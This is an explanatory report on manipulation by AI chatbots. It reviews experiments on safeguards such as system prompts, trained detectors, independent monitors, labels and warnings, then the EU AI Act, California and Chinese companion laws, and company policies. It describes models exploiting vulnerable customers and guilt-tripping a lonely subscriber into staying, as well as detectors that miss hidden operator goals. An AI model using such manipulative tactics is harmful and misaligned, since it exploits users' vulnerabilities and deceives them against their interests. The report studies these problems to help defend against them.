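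To study political persuasion, researchers could recruit several thousand regular chatbot users before an election and ask permission to see their conversations. The operator would randomly give some of them a version that declined to favour any candidate, and the researchers would survey everyone's views each month. The study would have to be very large to detect a shift as small as 0.1%, but a smaller study could rule out the large effects that people fear most.

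Anthropic calls for interviews with users, analysis of many conversations from the same person, and randomised trials. Interviews would help researchers learn whether a man who let Claude write to his daughter would still have sent that message a week later, which they can't learn from records.

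## Tests of safeguards against manipulation

A company can try to prevent manipulation by changing its model, monitoring conversations or warning users. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, proposed an early scheme for choosing safeguards. They thought existing ones concentrated on outcome harm and neglected process harm. Their scheme therefore starts from the mechanisms of persuasion, the psychological processes a message sets off, and ranks six groups of them from most to least risky:

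1. deception and lack of transparency
2. manipulative strategies, such as guilt, fear and gaslighting (making someone doubt their sense of reality)
3. anthropomorphism, or seeming human
4. building trust and rapport
5. altering the choice environment, for example by setting a default or leaving out relevant facts
6. personalisation

Personalisation comes last because telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast, or an environmentally conscious one that it emits less carbon, doesn't impair anyone's reasoning. But the ranking may be a poor guide to what influences people most. In the experiment with sponsored books, the tactic most closely linked to sales was disparaging the other books, partly by describing them dully. That tactic belongs mainly in the fifth group.

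The safeguards in the scheme are tools for developers, such as prompts, further training and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Researchers have since tested these mostly on models, without human participants. The larger trials with people have tested labels and warnings, which the scheme leaves to others.

### Changing the model

The easiest safeguard to add is a system prompt that tells the model not to manipulate anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues warned that such prompts can be fragile, and later results support this. An instruction to respect users' autonomy improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results in the CogManip test but made little difference to GPT-5.4's. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model not to deceive anyone, it still used manipulative cues in about one reply in eleven. A prompt also offers no protection against a dishonest operator, who can delete it.

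A model's training is harder for operators to undo. A developer could train a model to give balanced reasons by rewarding replies that include the strongest considerations on each side and penalising those that omit something important. This would deal with one-sided true claims, which most other safeguards miss. But it is difficult to decide what counts as balance. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people.

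There is little direct evidence on whether such training would protect users. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who instructed GPT-5.4-mini to sell seat selection to an airline customer who was short of money. The model advised the customer not to pay. Some models can therefore put a customer's interests before an operator's goal, but the researchers tested finished models, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

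A developer can also limit what the model knows about its users, but this would probably not make a chatbot much less persuasive. In the largest political experiments, facts about the listener added less than half a point to persuasion. Deleting old conversations would not have helped the simulated customers in Jiang and colleagues' study either, because the customers mentioned their money worries in the same message as their question. The researchers also tried a privacy rule that told assistants not to repeat personal details, but a sales pitch can exploit someone's poverty without mentioning it. Their detector still picked out exploitative replies about as well as before, so the rule evidently had not eliminated them.

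Limits on memory and data are more useful against a company that wants to find vulnerable customers and approach them at a bad moment. They also protect privacy, whatever their effect on persuasion.

### Detecting manipulation in a conversation

A classifier can check each reply before the user sees it, or search stored conversations for problems. Developers can make one by giving a general-purpose language model a definition of manipulation, or by training a smaller model on labelled examples. The second method seems to work much better. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to recognise exploitative sales pitches. These models were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with about 62% for the best general-purpose models.

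The same sentence can be harmless or exploitative depending on what the customer has said. "This will take the worry off your hands" is ordinary sales talk to a calm customer, but it puts pressure on one who has just said she is too anxious to think straight.

The trained detectors missed 14% to 30% of exploitative pitches to customers who had said they were vulnerable, depending on the vulnerability and the type of model, compared with 3% to 16% of those to customers who had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suspect that sympathy makes exploitation harder to detect, because a comforting sentence and an exploitative one may use most of the same words.

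Detectors were also less accurate on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. Models tended to offer anxious customers relief, to describe a cost as a saving or an investment when money was tight, and to present themselves as someone to rely on when a customer had nobody to talk to. A detector trained on three vulnerabilities may therefore miss the tactic used for a fourth. When tested on the fourth, such a detector had a 73% chance of scoring an exploitative pitch above an ordinary one, compared with 84% for a detector trained on the same number of examples covering all four.

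Even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sales pitches are exploitative, and that a detector is right 83% of the time about both kinds:

- exploitative pitches flagged: 0.83 × 500 = 415
- ordinary pitches flagged: 0.17 × 9,500 = 1,615

Only about one flag in five would be correct. That may be accurate enough to choose conversations for a person to review, but not to block replies automatically or fine the operator.

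Proving that an operator caused a sales pitch is harder still. The detectors still recognised exploitation when the system prompt instructed models to hide their goal. But detectors trained only on openly stated goals did little better than chance at telling whether a pitch came from an operator's instruction or the model's own preference. Two people who tried the same task were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training detectors on several methods of hiding a goal helped considerably, but they were less reliable with methods they had not seen in training.

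Other researchers have had less success with classifiers. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried to identify tactics and hidden aims from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. This task was harder than the one Jiang and colleagues set, because it required choosing among 17 tactics and five aims rather than answering a yes-or-no question. Jiang and colleagues also tested their detectors only on replies that two models had labelled the same way, and real conversations will contain many of the ambiguous cases this excluded.

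A filter that looks for manipulative tactics suits the view that manipulation is pressure, and it can also catch some trickery. It misses a chatbot that truthfully describes the advantages of a sleep supplement but never mentions the disappointing trials. To detect that omission, a classifier would need the information the reply left out.

### A second model that checks or argues back

A second model could give the user what the first one omitted, by checking each claim or arguing for the other side. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that developers use AI debaters during training to help human raters notice manipulation they would otherwise miss.

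The evidence that this would help users is mostly indirect. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a second chatbot that corrected the first one's false claims more than reversed the effect. But it spoke last, so the result doesn't show what happens when two models argue in turn. The benefit may also depend on having the checker present each time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not leave them with a lasting ability to judge claims for themselves.

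A fact-checker would stop a chatbot from lying about a rival's prices, but it would approve a list of true but selective claims. An opponent could point out what the list leaves out, but the user would then have twice as much to read, which may not help someone who has just received 37 claims in 14 minutes.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Watchdog* that the second model, which monitors the chatbot, should be separate from the chatbot's provider and not share its incentives. They chose an open model for their monitor, partly so that a future version could run on the user's own device and keep conversations private. But an independent monitor can still be wrong, and they cite an experiment in which mistaken monitors steered people away from accurate information.

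### What users notice by themselves

Users would need less protection if they could recognise and dismiss manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 regular chatbot users about eleven dark patterns. Participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The table shows the results for six of the patterns.

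| Pattern | What the chatbot did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Became sexually explicit in role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Added products to advice about light and sleep | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding | Gave a very long answer about a simple coding bug | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | Flattered a user who asked it to guess their IQ | 17 of 34 |
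| Opaque sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

People noticed broken social rules, obvious advertising and intrusive questions. They were more likely to miss behaviour that resembled ordinary politeness or thoroughness, or that didn't interfere with their task. In one example, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant found this "heart-warming" at first, but felt deceived after comparing it with a more responsible reply.

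Some people excused manipulation after recognising it, preferring the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 such cases (18%). One called flattery "manipulating you, just not in a bad way", and another accepted product recommendations as part of the business model. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, since a person who knows that a compliment is exaggerated and enjoys it anyway has not obviously lost any autonomy.

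These rates probably overstate how often people notice the patterns in daily life, where they have no neutral reply to compare and no interviewer asking about manipulation. All the participants were under 30. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were not consistently better at spotting the patterns, so general familiarity with chatbots may offer little protection.

### Labels that identify an AI

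Labelling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive if people trust AI less than human experts or examine its arguments more carefully. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

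Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. There was some sign that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Noels and colleagues list earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can rate an argument as weaker and still change their minds because of it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

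*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) repeated the test with a live chatbot and 1,500 British adults. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinions moved by 13.1 points in that group and by 12.6 in the group with no label. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of the group without it also knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly a third of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

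Labels could matter more on a forum such as r/changemyview, where readers assume that the other members are people. In an obvious chatbot conversation, a label gives users little new information. It doesn't reveal the operator's aim, and it doesn't prevent pressure or one-sided evidence.

### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points. People argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier or leave sooner.

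The experiment presented the chatbot throughout as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so knowing roughly who was behind it was evidently not enough to produce this effect. Participants may have reacted to the stated aim, the method or the discovery that the chatbot had been instructed to hide something, but they saw all three together, so the experiment can't separate them. A campaign with nothing to hide might therefore lose less influence by publishing its instructions.

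The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The labels gave no warning about how the chatbot would describe the other books, so a notice such as "This assistant has been told to make the other books sound less appealing" might work better.

Of the safeguards tested on people, this kind of disclosure addresses hidden influence most directly, and it gives people some of the information they need for meaningful consent. It is less useful against guilt trips, because the target usually knows what the speaker wants. It also depends on the operator telling the truth, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

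### Warnings before and during a conversation

A general warning about chatbots doesn't need the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a short notice before they discussed politics with a chatbot. It warned that chatbots can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

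The average reduction was only about two points out of 100, because opinions didn't move very far in many of the conversations. People's trust in AI generally did not fall significantly. A notice this short would be easy to add to a chatbot, but people might stop reading it after seeing it repeatedly, and the experiments covered only one conversation per person.

Inoculation, which requires more of people, exposes them to a weakened example of a misleading argument or tactic so that they can resist the real thing later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. One campaign showed 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating to about 5.4 million YouTube users. In a lesson on chatbots, users might write a flattering sales pitch and then look for the same tactic in a conversation.

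Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared teaching people about dark patterns beforehand with warning them during the conversation. They asked 150 people to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot used ten scripted dark patterns, such as praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the one next to it. Some participants learned about dark patterns beforehand, and some of these also wrote an example. Others saw an animated dog on the screen that barked when a separate model detected a dark pattern.

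With no safeguard, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. The barking dog reduced this to 53.7% when people could dismiss its warning. When they had to write a reply before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. Neither form of advance training reduced the rate significantly, but with only 150 people in five groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is therefore stronger evidence that the dismissible warning helps than that advance training doesn't.

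People who resisted the suggestions did not necessarily recognise them as manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the barking dog warning did not noticeably change this. A warning may simply make people pause before accepting a suggestion.

Smith and colleagues tested much more detailed warnings with 488 people, who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. After the third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When people clicked on a reply, they saw the wording highlighted and an explanation of the tactic and its aim.

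People without these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while people with them moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. This is the largest effect among these trials, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The warnings relied on the chatbot's own record of which tactic it had planned to use, which no outside monitor would have. The researchers used this record because their attempt to detect tactics from the text had failed. Participants may also have reported smaller changes because the interface had just told them they were being manipulated.

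Even with the tags, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one message in twenty, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. In serious cases, it might be better to help them leave.

### The cost of too much protection

A safeguard that makes people resist every argument also makes them resist arguments that would correct their mistakes. Suppose a man believes that a home remedy will cure an infection that needs antibiotics. A chatbot that never tries to change anyone's mind would describe both options and leave him in danger. It would not have manipulated him, but his choice would still be far from the one he would make with good information and time to think.

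The trials of warnings mostly measured how much the warnings reduced persuasion, not whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. Smith and colleagues did not test their interface on an honest assistant, so they could not measure how much useful advice people would reject after a false alarm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions made people more willing to support penalties against the campaign behind it. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction.

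Some evidence suggests that warnings weaken good arguments less. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9.1 points. However, the warning could have reduced the effect by as much as six points, so this doesn't prove that warnings leave debunking unaffected.

In the same study, asking the AI to be concise cut its side of the conversation from about 1,230 words to 590 and the number of claims by about a third, with no clear loss of effect. Stricter limits may do more harm. When researchers held a chatbot to the length and pace of human debaters, its advantage over them disappeared and people said they had learned less. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was the change that clearly weakened debunking in *Just the Facts*.

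Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims looks like a better compromise. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. The chatbot could still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

Orchinik and Rand want future research to find ways of making people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything. To test whether a warning does this, researchers could give people the same warning before a conversation in which the chatbot is randomly assigned to argue for a true claim or a false one. A good warning would reduce belief in the false claims much more than belief in the true ones.

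## Laws and company rules on manipulation

A warning that makes a sales chatbot less persuasive also reduces its operator's sales, so few operators will add one unless they have to. The most general law against manipulation by AI is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerable people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both points unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

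### What the European ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system meets all its conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain them with examples. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledged in its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

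The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the other two being added. This made the ban much more relevant to chatbots, which influence people through text they can read.

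The Commission says the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate. A model may learn such techniques from its training data, or because they win approval from the people who rate its replies. The ban could therefore cover a model like those that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings, if a company released one. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation by a system whose provider took suitable precautions. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, because the Commission accepts that people can recognise a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it.

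The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour or have that as its objective. A slight influence is not enough. An authority would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. If a chatbot tailors its manipulation to one person, the authority can consider the effect on that person instead.

The distortion must come from an appreciable loss of a person's ability to make an informed decision, and that loss must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission considers that, to make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. A shopper who knows everything about a sleep supplement except that the chatbot earns a commission on it might not be making an informed decision. The authority needs good evidence that the system is likely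 to cause a bad decision, but it doesn't have to find someone who has already made one.

Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injury would count as significant, but bruises normally would not. Manipulation that causes only process harm therefore does not break this rule, however blatant it is.

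Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. An authority must show that significant harm is likely, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a vulnerability, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still violate point (a).

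A company that breaks either rule faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

### A companion app and a lonely subscriber

Suppose a 45-year-old woman lives alone and pays €15 a month for a companion app. When she tries to cancel, the app's chatbot writes that it will be alone in the dark, and that it had thought she was different from the people who abandoned it. She feels guilty and keeps her subscription for another year, which costs her €180.

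The message is probably a manipulative technique, because it uses her loneliness to change her behaviour. It may also be deceptive, since it implies that the software will suffer. It also seems to have changed her decision, as she was about to cancel. An authority could test whether it has this effect on other users by comparing cancellation rates after this message and after a plain one.

It is harder to show that the message impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She knew the price and how to cancel, and the company would say that she changed her mind. The authority could reply that she did not understand how months of conversation had made her susceptible to such a plea.

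The case would probably fail because losing €180 over a year is unlikely to be significant harm for someone with an ordinary income. The Commission would apply the ban to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicide. It would not apply the ban to an app that uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged but is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The woman's situation is somewhere between these examples. If she had also stopped seeing her friends and begun to lose sleep, the authority would have a much stronger case.

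Point (b) wouldn't help her, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers. It might help a fifteen-year-old in the same position, since the Commission takes a stricter view of harm to children.

She would probably do better under consumer law. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a commercial decision they would not otherwise make. Keeping a subscription is such a decision, and the directive doesn't require significant harm. A company can breach it even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading, so it could also cover some of the one-sided true claims that most safeguards miss.

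### Who enforces the Act

The 2026 amendment changed who would investigate such an app. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. OpenAI would therefore normally answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while a small companion-app company that pays to use OpenAI's model would answer to a national regulator.

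Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its system and order it to keep data. If a company promises to change, the Office can make that promise binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The Act's first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not manipulation (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Action against companion apps has come through other laws. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a €5 million fine that Italy imposed on Replika under data protection law, settlements in five wrongful-death cases, and a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. Companion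 companies therefore face legal costs, but a settlement or a complaint does not establish that a chatbot manipulated anyone.

### Manipulation as a risk of the model

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, the systems on which companies build chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission again named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk when enforcement was about to begin.

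The code mainly addresses models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It highlights long conversations, personalised targeting, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A company must work out how such harm could happen, test its model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards before going ahead. It also reports its reasoning to the AI Office. A guilt trip in one companion app would matter under the code mainly as evidence of what the model might do on a large scale.

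Providers must meet the legal duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### Companion laws in California and China

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs through humanlike conversation. It exempts bots that only provide customer service, so it would not apply to an energy supplier's sales assistant. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

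When operators know a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first companion law with protections tailored to minors. New York already had a more general companion law.

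An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers removed both provisions before passing the bill. The lonely subscriber would therefore have no claim over the guilt trip if she knew that her companion was an AI. But people injured by a breach of the law can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

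In China, five government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, published rules on humanlike AI services in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules took effect on 15 July. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* links them to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older adults.

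The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules from December 2025 covered services for the public in mainland China but not systems that companies use internally, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains. Under the draft, providers could not make dependence a design goal or use "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. They had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave when they asked to. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five companion apps would probably have broken the rule on letting users leave. The draft indicates the regulator's aims, but companies' duties depend on the final text.

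The Chinese rules also have aims beyond protecting users, including national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A government that can punish emotional manipulation on national security grounds may also use that power against political speech it dislikes.

The EU may soon have its own law on AI companions. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require companions that minors can use, and many general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways that are likely to create emotional dependency. It would not protect the 45-year-old woman. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) describes the proposal and asks how a provider can test for a harm that may appear only over time. The four-week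 trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such testing is possible, but a company would need a comparison group and at least several weeks.

### What AI companies promise

Google DeepMind's main rule on manipulation concerns what a model can do. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities for which it sets thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company must then consider extra safeguards. For each threshold, it sets out how to reduce the risk and recommends a level of security, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

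Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" when it published the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and weapons. That category fits someone using a powerful model to spread propaganda better than it fits a companion app that learned in training to make users feel guilty.

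OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped a limit on persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks and graded it from low to critical. A model that still scored "high" after safeguards could not be released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April of that year, has no such limit for persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework was for severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also argued that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions.

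OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead set rules for its models' behaviour, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. These measures may deal with ordinary abuse better than a threshold for catastrophes would, but they do not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that covering persuasion had been one of the original framework's strengths. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the effect on politics was still unclear because AI's persuasive abilities there were in dispute. The contest between chatbots and champion debaters has since weakened that reason for waiting.

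OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to use psychological manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis to steer users towards the model's own agenda. It allows general political persuasion but not manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. The October 2025 version also discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, so ChatGPT should not try to make a lonely person feel guilty for leaving. OpenAI makes further promises about its own consumer products, including that customisation will not override its more important rules. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow these promises, but does not require them to.

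Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also refuse if an operator instructs it to manipulate users against their interests. It can still write a persuasive essay on request, because a user who asks for one knows it is one-sided.

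Of these documents, Anthropic's is closest to the philosophical view that manipulation gets around or subverts reason. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis would also cover an accurate but one-sided pitch, at least if the model was pursuing an aim of its own. Both companies use their documents in training, but neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules partly as a target. A user manipulated by a model can report the problem, but the rules give them no right to compensation.

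The table shows how each set of rules applies to the guilt trip that kept the woman subscribed. Each company's rules are applied as if one of its own chatbots had sent the message.

| Rule | Does the guilt trip break it? | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not, unless serious harm is likely | A fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU consumer law | Probably | Action by a consumer authority |
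| EU code of practice | Not by itself | Action by the AI Office if the company neglects its legal duties |
| California's SB 243 | No | A lawsuit by someone the breach injured |
| China's 2025 draft | Probably | Action by government agencies, under the final rules |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | No | Extra safeguards if a model reaches it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | OpenAI corrects the model |
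| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Anthropic corrects the model |

The company documents with the broadest definitions have the weakest penalties, and the law with the heaviest fine would probably not apply.

### Small losses and private conversations

A threshold of significant harm can miss a practice that costs many people a little. The airline customer in the study by Jiang and colleagues would lose up to $270 by taking the voucher instead of the refund. If 100,000 customers did the same, the total would be

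100,000 × $270 = $27 million

The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A loss of $270 might be significant for someone in extreme poverty but not for most passengers. Consumer law could cover the smaller losses from vouchers, but it would not cover influence on votes. A chatbot that changed the vote of one person in a thousand might decide an election without causing any voter a loss that an authority could measure.

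The EU's code of practice covers influence over large populations, but only by the most capable models. A campaign that used a small but persuasive model, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, would probably be outside the code. Regulators would therefore need rules on how people use persuasive systems as well as rules for the developers of the largest ones.

Manipulation is also hard to prove. European authorities do not have to prove intent, which helps when a model has learned manipulation by accident, but they need a plausible link between the technique and the decision. The woman's transcript would show what the app wrote, but not whether she would have cancelled after a neutral reply. Investigators who posed as customers might never see the guilt trip if the app used it only on people who were likely to give in, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did.

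Companies often have better evidence than anyone else, because they test different messages to see which ones keep customers. The AI Office could demand those results from the companies it supervises. If a company had never run such a test, the office could ask it to run one. These tests would measure the messages' effect without anyone reading private conversations, but they would not measure the harm done by the extra months of subscription.

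Company rules avoid some of these problems, since a developer can correct manipulative behavior without proving that it harmed anyone. But the company can also change its rules at any time without permission. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Signing the EU code limits this freedom somewhat. OpenAI has signed it, so it must assess harmful manipulation in its most capable models even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

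### The case for narrow bans

Governments could respond to these gaps by banning manipulation by AI whether or not it causes significant harm. The main objection is that people disagree about what manipulation is, and a vague ban on persuasive speech gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. Political campaigns and charities often appeal to fear, guilt or pity, sometimes with good reason. An official who could fine a chatbot's operator for making voters afraid of a policy would be tempted to target political opponents first.

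A clear legal line is easier to draw for sexual images than for manipulation. The EU's new bans cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, and lawmakers defended the bans as "closely tailored" limits on free expression. There is no equally clear test for whether a reminder about someone's children is relevant or manipulative.

A broad ban could also discourage useful persuasion. A company that risked a fine of 7% of its turnover whenever its chatbot argued firmly might train it never to do so. The chatbot might then leave dangerous false beliefs unchallenged, and the company would be much less likely to be fined for that than for a chatbot that occasionally pushed too hard.

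The Commission tries to allow such uses. It does not treat advertising as manipulative in itself, and it would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if learners freely consented. It also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it considers lawful under Article 5 because the benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. This example is harder to accept because the Commission does not mention whether the smokers agreed to the technique, and people can reasonably object to hidden influence even when it is good for them.

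The objections are weaker against rules about specific conduct. A regulator doesn't have to decide which arguments are fair to require that a company name the sponsor of a recommendation, or let people cancel without first reading a plea from their AI companion. Such rules would also be easier to check, because an inspector could cancel a subscription and see what happened. They would help the woman of 45 more than Article 5 does, and a modest fine would probably be enough to enforce them.
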